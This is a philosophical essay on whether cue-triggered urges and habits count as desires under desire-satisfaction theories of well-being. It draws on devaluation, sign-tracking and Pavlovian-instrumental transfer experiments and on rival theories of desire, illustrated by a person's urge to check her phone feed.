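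Suppose a friend whose taste Ana trusts tells her the novel gets much worse after the first chapter. She may no longer want to read it. But if the friend tells her there is nothing new on the feed, the badge may still give her the urge to look.

Dill and Holton infer that people have incentive salience desires mainly because such desires would explain addicts' cravings and relapses. Some medical evidence supports this. Berridge reports that 15 percent or more of the Parkinson's patients who take certain dopamine-stimulating drugs develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping, which usually decline when the patients reduce or stop the medication. A lower dose is unlikely to have given them new reasons not to gamble. But these cases are unusual and don't show how much of ordinary motivation is insensitive to reasons.

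Dill and Holton's account is awkward for desire theorists who hope to exclude urges by counting only intrinsic desires. They argue that pleasure normally causes us to want a food for its own sake, not as a means to more pleasure. If so, the urge for another chocolate is an intrinsic desire and counts. But a desire for the new device may be merely instrumental, although Dill and Holton think some cognitive desires are intrinsic too.

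They also suggest that incentive salience desires include at least our appetites for things like food, drink and sex. But the devaluation experiments, which use food, show that even a rat's pursuit of sugar can be goal-directed. So we can't sort desires into the two kinds by what they are for.

A desire that responds to reasons is also not quite the same as one that passes the devaluation test. The reader of reviews and the rats that had been ill after drinking sugar both have desires for a represented outcome, but the reader can revise hers in more ways. She stops wanting the device without ever touching it, while the rats had to taste the sugar again before they performed the first action less often.

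### Past pleasure and present good

A goal-directed desire involves beliefs and responds to changes in value. These two criteria concern only how a desire controls action, so meeting them doesn't show that satisfying the desire benefits us. A gambler's desire may meet both, for example, if he looks up the bus to the casino and stays at home when he learns that the casino is closed.

A goal-directed desire can also depend on a wrong estimate of an outcome's value. Rats trained while hungry kept working for food after they had been fed, and some of the thirsty rats did not work harder for a drink they turned out to want. Both groups were relying on what the outcome had been worth to them in another state. People can make similar mistakes about what they will enjoy. Reviews may make a woman want a device that she will put away after a week, or put her off one she would have loved.

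A desire theorist can reply that well-being consists in getting what one wants, whether or not one enjoys it. If the woman wanted the device only because she expected to enjoy it, then she wanted enjoyment for its own sake and didn't get it. If she wanted the device for its own sake, the theorist can appeal to Heathwood's requirement that she still want it while she has it. Once she has tried the device and lost interest, owning it does her no further good. In incentive learning, too, the first taste often removes the desire.

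This reply works less well when a desire is too weak. If the thirsty rats had never had the drink again, they would have missed something good for them. But they only weakly desired it, so the simple theory implies that they would have lost very little. The same is true of the woman who reads the bad reviews and never finds out that she would have loved the device. To count this as a serious loss, a desire theorist has to look beyond the woman's actual desires, perhaps to the ones she would have if she knew what the device was like.

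## Habits and whether they express preferences

Someone acting from habit may not be relying on any estimate of what an outcome is worth, unlike the thirsty rats and the reader of bad reviews, who relied on a wrong one. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) borrow the example of a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. He doesn't believe he can get in that way, and he has no wish to stand in front of a closed door. When he notices his mistake, he walks to another door.

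Habits usually begin as goal-directed actions. The professor first chose that door because it led to his office. Each time he used it, the link in his memory between approaching the building and walking to that door grew stronger, until seeing the building was enough to make him walk there. *A New Look at Habits and the Habit-Goal Interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) describes this as outsourcing control of the behavior to cues that used to accompany it. The cue can be a place, a person who is usually there, or the action that usually comes just before the habitual one.

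The original goal may then play little part. *The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) cites an experiment in which habitual runners saw words too briefly to be aware of them. Words for the places where they ran, such as "gym" or "forest", brought running to mind, but words for their goals in running did not.

This is why a habit can survive outcome devaluation. The pull of a goal-directed action, p × u, falls with u, the value of the outcome, but the link between the lever and the press does not depend on u. Making sugar unpleasant changes what the rat wants, but the lever still triggers the press.

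### What repetition leaves behind

Researchers disagree about what the brain stores when a habit forms. On one model, it stores a value for the response. Computer scientists call this model-free learning, because the learner keeps a running estimate of how well an action has paid off in a situation and needs no model of what the action leads to. If V is the stored value, r is the reward this time and α (alpha) is the rate of learning, then after each repetition:

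new V = V + α(r − V)

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed an alternative in 2019, on which the brain stores no value at all. A response gets stronger each time the person makes it in that situation, whether or not anything good comes of it. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses their rule, which looks like this if the maximum strength is 1:

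new H = H + α(1 − H)

If the person does something else in that situation, the 1 becomes a 0 and H falls.

Both models can explain why a response persists in the devaluation test. The rats get no nasty pellets during the test, so their new dislike has no effect on V, and H never depended on the pellets. The models make different predictions when someone keeps repeating a response that is no longer rewarded. Suppose Ana unlocks her phone on the sofa fifty times, and each time finds something worth 1 to her. With α at 0.1, V and H both reach 0.99. She then unlocks it twenty more times and finds nothing. V, the habit's strength on the stored-value model, falls to 0.12, while H, its strength on the repetition model, rises to almost 1.

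Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulation of a similar case in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. One action produced a reward half the time and another never did, and after a thousand trials the reward rates swapped. The goal-directed part of the simulation soon learned that the second action was better. The habit part went on favoring the first action until the goal-directed part had chosen the second often enough to form a new habit.

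Some of the evidence also favors the repetition model. Miller and colleagues point out that model-free learning mainly involves brain areas that support goal-directed action, not those that support habits. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, cite two studies in which people's reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to their performance on a devaluation test. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* fitted models to people's behavior and found that habits grew through repetition alone. But *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* points out that model-free learners resemble creatures of habit in one important way, since both respond on the basis of past rewards and not current goals. The two models are hard to separate in everyday life because people mostly repeat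 what has paid off.

### Overtraining in rats and people

Adams reported in 1982 that long training could make rats insensitive to devaluation. Moderately trained rats pressed a lever less once they no longer wanted the food it earned, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. These rats had only one action to perform and one outcome to earn. De Wit and colleagues cite later work in which rats that could choose between two actions remained goal-directed even after extensive training.

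Researchers have struggled to get the same result in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues found that people who had spent three days practicing pressing keys for snacks were less sensitive to devaluation than people who had spent one. Their experiment had 31 participants, and it was still the only demonstration of this effect in people when de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it.

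| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Press a key to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| Press a key for M&M's or Fritos | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
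| Press a key for M&M's or popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In each experiment the researchers then made some outcomes worthless, for example by disconnecting the electrode on one wrist or by letting people eat their fill of one snack. People responded less for the worthless outcome, and longer training did not reliably change this. In the shock experiment, responses to the cue that had become harmless fell by an average of 74 percent, compared with 2 percent for the other cue. The two snack experiments closely followed Tricomi's. The second snack experiment added a test under time pressure, in which participants pressed about 22 times on average for the snack they still wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other.

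These failures don't show that people have no habits. Participants in the snack experiments still pressed quite often for food they had eaten their fill of. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people may easily override a habit during a simple laboratory task, or that a few days of training is too short to form one. They cite a diary study in which people took between 18 and 254 days to form a new habit, with an average of 66. But they warn that someone may keep working for a devalued outcome because her goal-directed control is weak rather than because her habit is strong.

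Newer work has added to the doubts about the tests. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, examined another standard method, in which a response that used to earn a reward now prevents it. This method did no better at revealing the effect of long training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that experimenters who don't reduce an outcome's value enough can mistake a goal-directed action for a habit, because people who still want the snack a little have a reason to keep pressing. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports more encouraging results. Longer training did produce habits in participants who trained on a phone app, which is closer to Ana's situation than a laboratory is.

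### Stale popcorn

Habits built up over years may be easier to find. Neal and colleagues gave 98 people boxes of popcorn, some an hour old and some a week old, and showed them fifteen minutes of trailers in a campus cinema. Another 60 people ate theirs in a meeting room while watching music videos. In a second experiment, 89 people watched trailers in the cinema while holding a box with a handle that left only one hand free, either the hand they normally used or the other one.

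Habitual popcorn eaters disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. The table shows Neal and colleagues' estimates, in percentage points, of how much less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale, for people with weak, moderate and strong habits of eating popcorn at the cinema. The negative number means people ate more of the stale popcorn than the fresh.

| Setting | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
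|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Meeting room | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Cinema, usual hand | 12 | 1 | −9 |
| Cinema, other hand | 0 | 6 | 13 |

In the first experiment, people with strong habits ate about 63 percent of the box of popcorn in the cinema, with no statistically significant difference between fresh and stale. In the meeting room, they ate much less of the stale popcorn than the fresh. In the second experiment, the difference was again not significant when they used their usual hand. They ate less of the stale popcorn when they used the other hand, but that difference fell just short of significance.

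The estimate still shows a drop of 10 points, and it is imprecise enough that the true drop could be 20. Neal and colleagues also asked people about their existing habits instead of creating habits in the experiment, and they excluded 31 people who refused the popcorn or ate none, which is what a goal-directed person might do with stale popcorn. But if habitual eaters just cared less about staleness, changing the room or the hand they ate with should not have made them eat less of the stale popcorn.

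When Neal and colleagues asked 22 people in a pilot study why they ate popcorn at the cinema, 17 said it tasted good. People may believe this even when the cinema is prompting them to eat. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) suggest that when a setting brings a response to mind, people can mistake that response for their own choice or intention. So we can't always find out whether an action expresses a preference by asking the person who did it.

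### Noticing a habit and noticing an urge

Dill and Holton argue that people can override a habit once they notice it, whereas an urge persists and has to be resisted. The most effective treatment for habits such as nail-biting and thumb-sucking teaches people to monitor the habit and then do something else instead, and the monitoring seems to matter most. A smoker may also reach for a cigarette without noticing, but once he notices, he still has to resist the craving.

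The professor didn't have to resist a longing for the closed door. Some nail-biters would say that they also feel an urge, so habit and desire can occur together, and noticing a habit may not always be enough to stop it. But when an action is purely habitual, stopping it seems to leave no desire unsatisfied, so it is hard to see how the person could be worse off for having stopped, even on the Frustration View.

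### Whether completing a habit is good for anyone

A desire theorist can say that a habit is not a desire, so carrying one out does not in itself benefit anyone. A desire counts toward well-being only if it has a satisfaction condition, and it is unclear what a habit's would be. Getting into the building can't be the condition for the professor's habit, because the habit takes him to the old door even though he knows he can't get in there. The only other candidate is performing the habitual response itself. But then a habitual popcorn eater would benefit from every handful of stale popcorn she ate, even if she disliked it. Similarly, the man in Warren Quinn's example would benefit from turning on every radio he saw, though he sees nothing good in doing so.

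The repetition model makes this result even less plausible. If habits count and their strength depends only on repetition, we could improve a woman's life by getting her to tap a table whenever she sat down until she did it automatically, and then letting her carry on, even if she had never seen any point in it.

Completing a habit can have good effects. A man who locks his front door without thinking gets a locked house, which he wants. An interrupted routine can also be upsetting, and people want not to be upset. A desire theorist can explain both the benefit and the harm through desires the person has anyway, without counting the habit as another desire.

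*Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* challenges the idea that habitual behavior involves no desire. It argues that psychologists have been too quick to dismiss goal-based explanations of it. Perhaps some people eat popcorn at the cinema, even when it is stale, because it is part of the evening they want. If so, eating it may satisfy a desire. But this would show that fewer of our routines are habits in the strict sense, not that such habits are good for us.

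A habit may be evidence of a preference even if it is not one itself. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people can learn from their automatic behavior by working out which beliefs and desires would have made it rational, and then adopting them. A person who turns on the light whenever he enters a room does so because it has usually been useful, although he may also do it when a baby is asleep there. Habits can also preserve information that the person has forgotten, just as people can know they liked a restaurant without remembering what they ate.

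Cushman recognizes that it is harder to learn about desires from habits. Habit learning and reasoning start from the same basic rewards, so a man who habitually eats cake seems to learn nothing by concluding that he likes cake. Cushman answers that the two processes estimate the value of means differently. Reasoning predicts an action's likely results, while habit learning reinforces actions that led to good results before. For example, a tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving may realize that this is a good way to win points, and start to plan for it.

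This result has limited significance for a theory of well-being, because the tennis player has learned about a means to winning, and most desire theorists count only what people want for its own sake. Cushman also calls the inferred desires a useful fiction, because people construct them rather than discover desires they already had. He thinks they are useful because, on average, they promote biological fitness, which may not be what is good for the person.

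In a commentary on Cushman, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argue that rationalization is rare. They discuss one of his examples, in which people tricked into thinking they had chosen a vacation destination came to like it more, though the average rating rose by only 0.08 points on a six-point scale. But a habit could be evidence of what someone used to prefer even if nobody ever rationalized it.

How good this evidence is depends on what the brain stores. A stored value at least records past rewards, whereas the strength of a response records only what the person did, including, on Miller and colleagues' model, what she did from habit. Suppose Ana deliberately unlocked her phone ten times and then did it sixty times without thinking. By the rule above, almost all of the habit's present strength comes from the sixty. An observer who treated each of them as a new choice would greatly overestimate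 how much she cares about unlocking her phone. And if the first ten were responses to the badge, the habit is evidence of an old urge, not of anything she thought worth doing.

People do keep some habits because they approve of them. Wood (2017), in *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology*, emphasizes that habits help people control themselves and achieve long-term goals. A woman who wants to stay fit may run every morning without deciding to each time, and she could fairly object if we said her running had nothing to do with what she wants. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in Action*, argues that habitual actions are automatic but still under people's control, so people are responsible for them.

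On a desire theory, a habitual runner benefits from running because she wants to be fit or wants to run. If she no longer wanted either, the habit might last for a while, but a desire theorist would have no reason to think it was still doing her good. Sometimes a person wants the habit itself. A man may want to be someone who thanks bus drivers without having to think about it, and each automatic thank-you then helps satisfy that desire. But a person doesn't endorse a habit merely by failing to break it, since they may not know they have it.

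Ana neither notices nor cares that she has unlocked her phone, so it seems right to give her habit no weight. She may have acquired it during a month when her father was in the hospital and she kept checking for news. In that case the habit is evidence of something she wanted then, but unlocking the phone tonight does nothing for her. If she had instead kept the habit so that her sister could reach her in the evenings, unlocking the phone would help satisfy a desire she still has.

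If Ana noticed the phone in her hand, she could probably put it down. Once she has seen the badge, though, she may still feel drawn to the feed after putting the phone away. A theorist who leaves out the habit because it involves nothing Ana wants can't leave out the urge for the same reason, unless the urge isn't really for anything either.

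## Whether cue-triggered wanting has an object that can be satisfied

If Ana's urge is a desire, something must count as getting what she wants. The urge usually leads her to open the feed, but that doesn't show that opening it is what she wants. She might want the badge to go away, or to see whatever is new, or just to scroll. Or the badge might have made her restless without making her want anything in particular. On the simple theory, we can't add 9 points for satisfying the urge until we specify what would satisfy it.

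Philosophers usually specify the object of a desire with a sentence. In *Desire and Satisfaction*, Shaw (2019) describes what he calls the standard view, that a desire is a relation between a person and a proposition, something that can be true or false. For example, Ana's desire to read the novel is a desire that she read it. The desire is satisfied if she does and frustrated if she doesn't.

The neuroscientists Robinson and Berridge define incentive salience as a form of desire that spurs an animal to approach and consume whatever stimulus the brain has attached it to. A stimulus is a thing, not a proposition, so it can't be true or false. Some philosophers, including Michelle Montague and Friederike Moltmann, question whether desires are attitudes to propositions, so they may accept that a person can simply desire a cigarette. But a desire theorist would still need to know what has to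 happen to the cigarette for the desire to be satisfied, since a smoker doesn't get what she wants if the cigarette is out of reach.

### Eating and drinking a light

Animals often approach and peck or bite a cue that comes on just before a reward, even though this does nothing to earn the reward. Psychologists call this sign-tracking. Jenkins and Moore (1973), in *The Form of the Auto-Shaped Response with Food or Water Reinforcers*, studied it in pigeons, using a key that lit up before grain or water arrived. They filmed the birds at high speed, recorded the force of each contact and had judges rate the movements. Hungry pigeons pecked the key as if eating the grain they were about to receive, and thirsty pigeons pecked it as if drinking the water.

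If the pigeons had wanted only to touch the light, both groups could have pecked it the same way. The difference in their pecks suggests that they were treating the light as food or water, which makes the reward a better candidate than the cue for the object of their wanting. But the pigeons may not have wanted anything. The light may have come to trigger the movement that grain or water triggers, much as Rolls thinks a bell can trigger salivation.

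Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, think that animals and people do come to want cues for their own sake. On their account, the brain forms a desire for whatever it registers when dopamine is released, which can include cues that came before the reward. They mention cocaine users who scrabble for white specks that are only sugar grains or pebbles, and smokers who prefer puffing on nicotine-free cigarettes to receiving nicotine through a vein. The cocaine users may be mistaking the specks for cocaine, in which case they want cocaine, not the specks. The smokers' preference is harder to explain as a mistake, and suggests that they want to smoke, not merely to have nicotine in their blood.

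If the urge is for the cue itself, Ana may get what she wants as soon as she sees the badge, or at the latest when she taps it. She would then get 9 points under the theory even if the feed never loaded.

### Working for one reward or for any

The transfer experiments described earlier show that a cue can make an animal work harder. *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* describes a version with more cues and levers, which helps to show what the animal is working for. Rats learn that three cues each signal a different food. Separately, they learn that one lever earns the first food and another earns the second. Neither lever earns the third. The experimenters then present the cues while the rats press, without providing any food. The table shows the typical result, with pellets and sugar solution as the first two foods.

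| Food the cue announces | Pressing for pellets | Pressing for sugar solution |
|---|---|---|
| Pellets | Rises | Does not rise |
| Sugar solution | Does not rise | Rises |
| A third food | Rises | Rises |

The first two rows show specific transfer, and the third shows general transfer. In *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, Campese and Laurent (2023) describe general transfer as energizing any action whose outcome is of the same broad kind as the one the cue predicts, such as anything pleasant.

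Both effects occur in people. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and cue-guided behavior in humans*, participants averaged 8.28 responses for the reward that a cue signaled and 2.25 for the other reward. *General Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in humans* isolated the general effect. Cues for one reward made participants respond more for a different reward than did a cue that had never been paired with a reward.

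The amphetamine experiment used only one kind of reward, so it couldn't show whether the rats' extra pressing was for sugar in particular. According to *The role of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis*, specific and general transfer depend on different parts of the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens. Blocking dopamine receptors abolishes general transfer in rats, and a similar drug reduces it in people. This makes it harder to find a definite object in incentive salience, because general transfer, the effect that most clearly needs dopamine, isn't tied to a particular reward.

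The division may be less clear. *Changes in Dopamine Transmission in the Nucleus Accumbens Shell and Core* suggests that dopamine contributes to both effects, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. It cites an experiment in which a cue for alcohol made rats press more for both alcohol and sugar, while a cue for sugar made them press more only for sugar. Whether a cue has a general effect may therefore depend on which reward it signals.

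General transfer also doesn't prove that the urge has no object. A hungry man can want something to eat without wanting any particular dish. A cue might produce a broad desire like this, which any food would satisfy, or it might only strengthen desires the animal already has. Researchers could test this by feeding the animal while the cue is still on. A broad desire should weaken once the animal has eaten, whereas a cue that merely amplifies other desires could go on amplifying them. The usual tests can't distinguish these possibilities because they provide no food.

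The first two rows of the table suggest that cues don't simply amplify every desire. If they did, the cue for pellets should also make rats press more for sugar, but it doesn't. *The three principles of action* points out that a leading model of transfer can't explain this. Something seems to suppress the general effect when the cue signals a food that the rat can earn with another lever, but it is unclear what.

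Specific transfer seems to give cue-triggered wanting an object, the reward associated with the cue. But in experiments by Lingawi, Sommer and their colleagues, the effect persisted after a full meal, which suggests that the cue may only remind the animal of that reward. *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety*, however, reports that eating one food to satiety disrupts the effect. If that is right, the cue's influence depends partly on whether the rat still wants the food.

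### Rats that wanted only sugar or only cocaine

Warlow and colleagues provide stronger evidence that an urge can have a particular target. Besides the shock rod experiment, they let rats choose between sugar and intravenous cocaine. Rats that received the amygdala stimulation whenever they earned sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, while those that received it with cocaine ignored sugar. If the stimulation had strengthened every desire, the rats should have pursued both.

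The rats weren't touching the shock rod just to get the laser stimulation. In *Wanting what hurts*, about 40 percent of the rats attracted to the rod would not work to turn on the laser by itself. These rats still touched the rod about 14 times a day, compared with 17 for the rats that would work for the laser, a difference that could be due to chance.

Holton and Berridge propose a mechanism by which dopamine could amplify motivation while the resulting urge still has a target. It involves two signals. The first, which they think is dopamine, gives an animal a lasting disposition to want whatever it is consuming at the time. The second produces the urge itself when a cue appears. They tentatively identify this second signal with bursts of glutamate, another chemical messenger, but admit that the evidence is "far from overwhelming". On this model, any dopamine present when the cue appears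 strengthens the second signal, which is for something in particular. The model fits an experiment they cite, in which people who had just eaten a full lunch of sandwiches ate more pizza after a taste of pizza, and more ice cream after a taste of ice cream.

Holton and Berridge conclude that an addict has an intrinsic desire for the drug. Their main argument, which Dill and Holton also apply to ordinary cravings for food, is that the craving can persist when the person expects no pleasure. This is a good reason to think the craving isn't for pleasure, but it leaves open whether the craving is for having the drug, taking it or some other effect of taking it.

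Holton and Berridge don't entirely agree about how much this wanting resembles ordinary desire. Berridge usually puts the word in quotation marks. Holton saw no need for them, and he prevailed, according to a footnote to their chapter.

### Any fish and any milk

Even if we knew that Ana wanted to open the feed, we might not know exactly what would satisfy her. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara argued that ordinary reports of desires leave out part of what would satisfy them. In her example, Fiona wants to catch a fish, but catching a poisoned minnow would not satisfy her desire, because she wants an edible fish big enough for a meal. *Underspecifying Desires* (2023) defends a similar claim, that what a report mentions may be necessary but not sufficient to satisfy the desire.

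Other philosophers have rejected the intuitions behind such examples, so Grant and Phillips-Brown argue from behavior instead in *Getting what you want* (2019). Millie is eating a cookie and wants some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she leaves it there. Grant and Phillips-Brown assume that people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. If any milk would satisfy Millie's desire, she should be disposed to drink the spoiled milk. She isn't, so her desire must be for something more specific.

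We could try the same test on Ana by telling her that the feed has nothing new on it. If the urge disappeared, we could infer that it had been for something new. If she opened the feed anyway, knowing it was empty, she might have a desire that opening it would satisfy, or she might have an urge that her beliefs don't guide, since a cue can move people whatever they believe. Grant and Phillips-Brown's principle is about what people do in light of their beliefs, so in the second case we couldn't use the test to find out what would satisfy the urge.

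Ruth Millikan's work suggests a way to assign an object to the urge without relying on beliefs. She argues that what a mental state represents depends on its biological function, and that some simple representations both describe and direct. A hen's food call, for example, signals to her chicks that there is food and gets them to come. A cue-triggered urge may similarly combine "food here" with "eat it", and eating the food would satisfy the second part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) counts Millikan among philosophers who hold that desires have the function of producing actions, even if they sometimes fail to. On this view, a hungry pigeon that pecks a plastic key hasn't got what it wants, because the urge's function is presumably to get the bird to eat.

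This approach favors the reward, or consuming it, over the cue. But it makes the object of an urge depend on the urge's biological function, which the person may not care about. The function of Ana's urge might be to keep her informed about her social group. She might not care about that while she is reading, but the theory would still have to count it as something she wants. It is also hard to see what function a rat fulfills by touching a rod that shocks it.

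### When the cue disappears

Ana shuts her phone in a drawer, and the urge soon fades. If it was a desire to open the feed, the standard view implies that it was frustrated, since she never opened it. On the simple theory, she would lose 9 points.

The same problem arises with hunger. In an example Shaw discusses, Tom wants to eat but loses his appetite and goes to bed without eating. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley think his desire was not frustrated, and that it would not have been satisfied if he had eaten anyway to avoid offending his host. They call such desires cancelled. A desire theorist who agreed with them could count Ana's lapsed urge as zero instead of −1 in the sum.

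Shaw thinks that McDaniel and Bradley conflate two senses of "satisfied". In one sense, a desire is satisfied if the thing desired happens. In the other, it is satisfied if it ends in the normal way, as a desire to eat ends when someone has eaten. Not every way of ending a desire satisfies it. Wittgenstein remarked that if a punch in the stomach took away his appetite for an apple, it would be absurd to conclude that he had wanted the punch. Similarly, we can't infer that Ana wanted her phone in the drawer just because putting it there ended the urge.

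The normal end of a cue-triggered urge is less clear. Getting the reward often makes the urge stronger. Holton and Berridge cite the peanut at a party that leads to many more, and the small dose of cocaine that increases craving. In the amphetamine experiment, the extra pressing ended when the cue did. If urges usually end because the cue has gone, they are rarely satisfied in Shaw's second sense. They could still be satisfied in the first sense, since Shaw allows for insatiable desires that still have an object, such as a desire to eat that persists however much the person eats.

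Heathwood's version of the theory counts a desire only while the person has it, which makes lapsed urges less of a problem. If Ana leaves the phone beside her and resists the urge for five minutes, she loses 9 × 5 = 45 on the Frustration View. If she puts it away after one minute and the urge stops at once, she loses only 9, because she no longer has a desire that can be frustrated.

That answer assumes that the desire has really gone. Desire theorists usually count desires that people have without feeling them, such as a sleeping mother's desire for her son's safety. Holton and Berridge say that drugs create "dispositional desires", which can last long after someone stops taking the drug. If these counted in the same way, a man who gave up smoking twenty years ago might be frustrated all day, even if he never thought about cigarettes. But Holton and Berridge add that such states "have no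 force" without a cue, and are more like dispositions to have desires.

The shock rod experiments support this. Rats touched the rod about 14 times a day when experimenters stimulated their D1 neurons. On a day without stimulation, they touched it about twice, no more than the control rats did. When stimulation resumed the next day, they touched it about 12 times. The rod was in front of them on the day without stimulation, so it would be strange to say they spent that day wanting something they couldn't have.

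### What the theory would have to count

| What the urge is for | What would satisfy Ana's urge | What the theory would count |
|---|---|---|
| The cue | Seeing or touching the badge | 9 points, even if the feed never loads |
| The reward | Seeing something new on the feed | 9 points, but only if there is something new |
| Consuming the reward | Scrolling through the feed | 9 points for scrolling, even through old posts |
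| Nothing, because it only strengthens other desires | Nothing | No points for the urge, but perhaps more for another desire |

If the urge is for the reward or for consuming it, the theory can count its satisfaction toward well-being. Warlow and colleagues' experiment with sugar and cocaine makes it plausible that some urges have one of these objects, though it can't show whether the urge is for sugar or for eating it. The difference matters for Ana whenever the badge lights up and there is nothing new to see. If the urge is for the cue, the theory can also count its satisfaction, but it's hard to believe that getting the cue is good for her.

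If the urge only strengthens other desires, nothing would satisfy it, so satisfying it can't be good for Ana. But it could still affect the sum. Suppose she already had a slight desire, of strength 1, to see her friends' news, and the badge raised it to 9. Opening the feed comes to 9 − 6 = +3 if we count the raised strength, but 1 − 6 = −5 if we count the original strength. So a theorist who denies that the urge has an object must still decide whether to count the strength it adds to other desires. The urge would drop out of the sum only if Ana had no desire that the badge could strengthen.

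## Theories of what desire is and what each would count

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, so Ana's urge may not count as one, even if opening the feed is exactly what would satisfy it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a woman who wants tea typically makes some, enjoys the thought of it, finds her mind returning to it and thinks it would be a good idea. Most theories treat one of these effects as essential to desire and the rest as things that usually accompany it. Ana's urge, her desire to read and her habit don't all have the same effects, so which of them count as desires depends on the theory.

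### Desire as a disposition to act

The most widely held theory builds on Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". Its simplest form defines desiring something as being disposed to act so as to bring it about. This is too broad, because a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith therefore add a role for beliefs. On Stalnaker's version, a person who desires something is disposed to do what would bring it about if her beliefs were true. If she wants a mango, she will tend to go to the fridge when she thinks it has one, and to the store when she thinks it doesn't.

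The main argument for this theory is that it explains why people act. If we know what someone is disposed to bring about and what they believe, we can predict much of what they will do without knowing how they feel.

Adding beliefs also excludes habits. The professor walked to a door he knew was closed, so no belief about getting in was guiding him. Ana unlocks her phone when she sits on the sofa with it in reach, but sitting down would not send her to the kitchen to fetch it. The urge triggered by the badge, however, might well make her cross the room, because she knows where the feed is and how to open it. The rats that climbed over a block to reach the shock rod also adjusted their route to where the rod was. But a pigeon that pecks a lit key as if it were grain probably isn't acting on a belief that pecking will get it fed. On Stalnaker's version, then, cue-triggered wanting is a desire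 only when beliefs guide the behavior it causes.

Critics reply that even a disposition guided by beliefs may not be a desire. Dennis Stampe imagined a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault, and whose belief disposes her to serve that way even though she doesn't want to double-fault. Philosophers such as Millikan, who define desires by their function, can answer that producing double faults is not the function of her belief. Quinn's man who turns on radios is a harder case. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, point out that he acts intentionally. He will enter a room if he thinks there is a radio in it, but not if he thinks the radio is wired to explosives, yet he sees nothing good about turning radios on.

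A defender can accept that this man has a desire, though a pointless one. This matters little if the theory is meant to explain behavior, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the same definition of desire in a theory of well-being.

### Pleasure in the prospect

Galen Strawson argued that a creature could have desires without being disposed to do anything. He imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent beings rooted to the surface of their planet. They think, feel and care a great deal about the weather, but they are unable to act and have no disposition to. If the thought of sunshine pleases them and the thought of rain doesn't, it is natural to say they want sunshine.

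A defender of the action theory could call this a wish rather than a desire. Smithies replies in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that the Watchers' feelings would still give them reasons. If they believed that prayer could bring out the sun, they would have some reason to pray, even if they could not be motivated to do it.

Strawson suggested that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when you believe you have it, or displeased when you believe you don't. Smithies thinks this needs revision because some desires disappear as soon as the person expects either to get what they want or not to get it. In one example, Charlotte wants to watch an obscure sport again, but it appeals to her only while she doesn't know whether she will get the chance. On the revised theory, she wants to watch it because she is disposed to feel pleasure in what she imagines when she imagines watching it.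 The more pleasure she is disposed to feel, the stronger her desire is.

Smithies argues that this theory explains how we know what we want. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you can imagine having one and notice how you feel, without having to watch your own behavior as you would watch someone else's. The theory also explains why Quinn's man has no reason to turn on radios, since the idea doesn't please him at all.

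One objection is that the theory leaves out things people clearly set out to do. For example, Bob has to walk a long way in the hot sun to buy beer, and he takes no pleasure in the thought of the walk. Smithies replies that Bob may be pleased to be making progress toward the beer, and that if he isn't, we can say he needs to walk but doesn't want to. This concession matters little to most desire theorists, because they exclude instrumental desires from well-being anyway.

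Fantasies are a more serious problem. Suppose a man loves to imagine leaving his job and family to live alone in the woods, but would never do it. Smithies says that the man does want this to some degree, but that stronger desires outweigh it. But Smithies also measures a desire's strength by the pleasure of imagining its object, and daydreams can be very pleasant. If we use this measure in the simple sum, the man could lose more than he gains from staying with his family, just because his daydreams are so pleasant.

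On cue-triggered wanting, Smithies thinks rats with raised dopamine are probably like Quinn's man. They pursue the food without feeling pleasure at the prospect, so they don't desire it. This is a guess about what rats feel before they eat, and it may not hold for every cue, since the rats that lacked sodium seemed to enjoy the prospect of salt. Ana's urge would count as a desire if the thought of the feed pleases her, but her habit would not, because unlocking the phone gives her no pleasure.

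### Seeming good and holding attention

People often do something because they think it is good. A father who judges that he should go to a meeting at his son's school may need no other motive. Some theories treat desires as judgments of this kind. On the simplest of them, to desire something is to believe that it is good. T. M. Scanlon holds that the desires that motivate us are judgments about what we have reason to do, and Alex Gregory also identifies desires with beliefs about reasons.

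The usual objection to treating desires as beliefs about goodness or reasons is that rats and small children want things but seem to have no concept of either. Gregory has tried to answer this objection. David Lewis argued that treating desires as beliefs about goodness leads to contradictions in standard decision theory, where new evidence changes a rational person's beliefs by one rule and her desires by another. Other philosophers have tried to avoid these contradictions by defining the belief differently.

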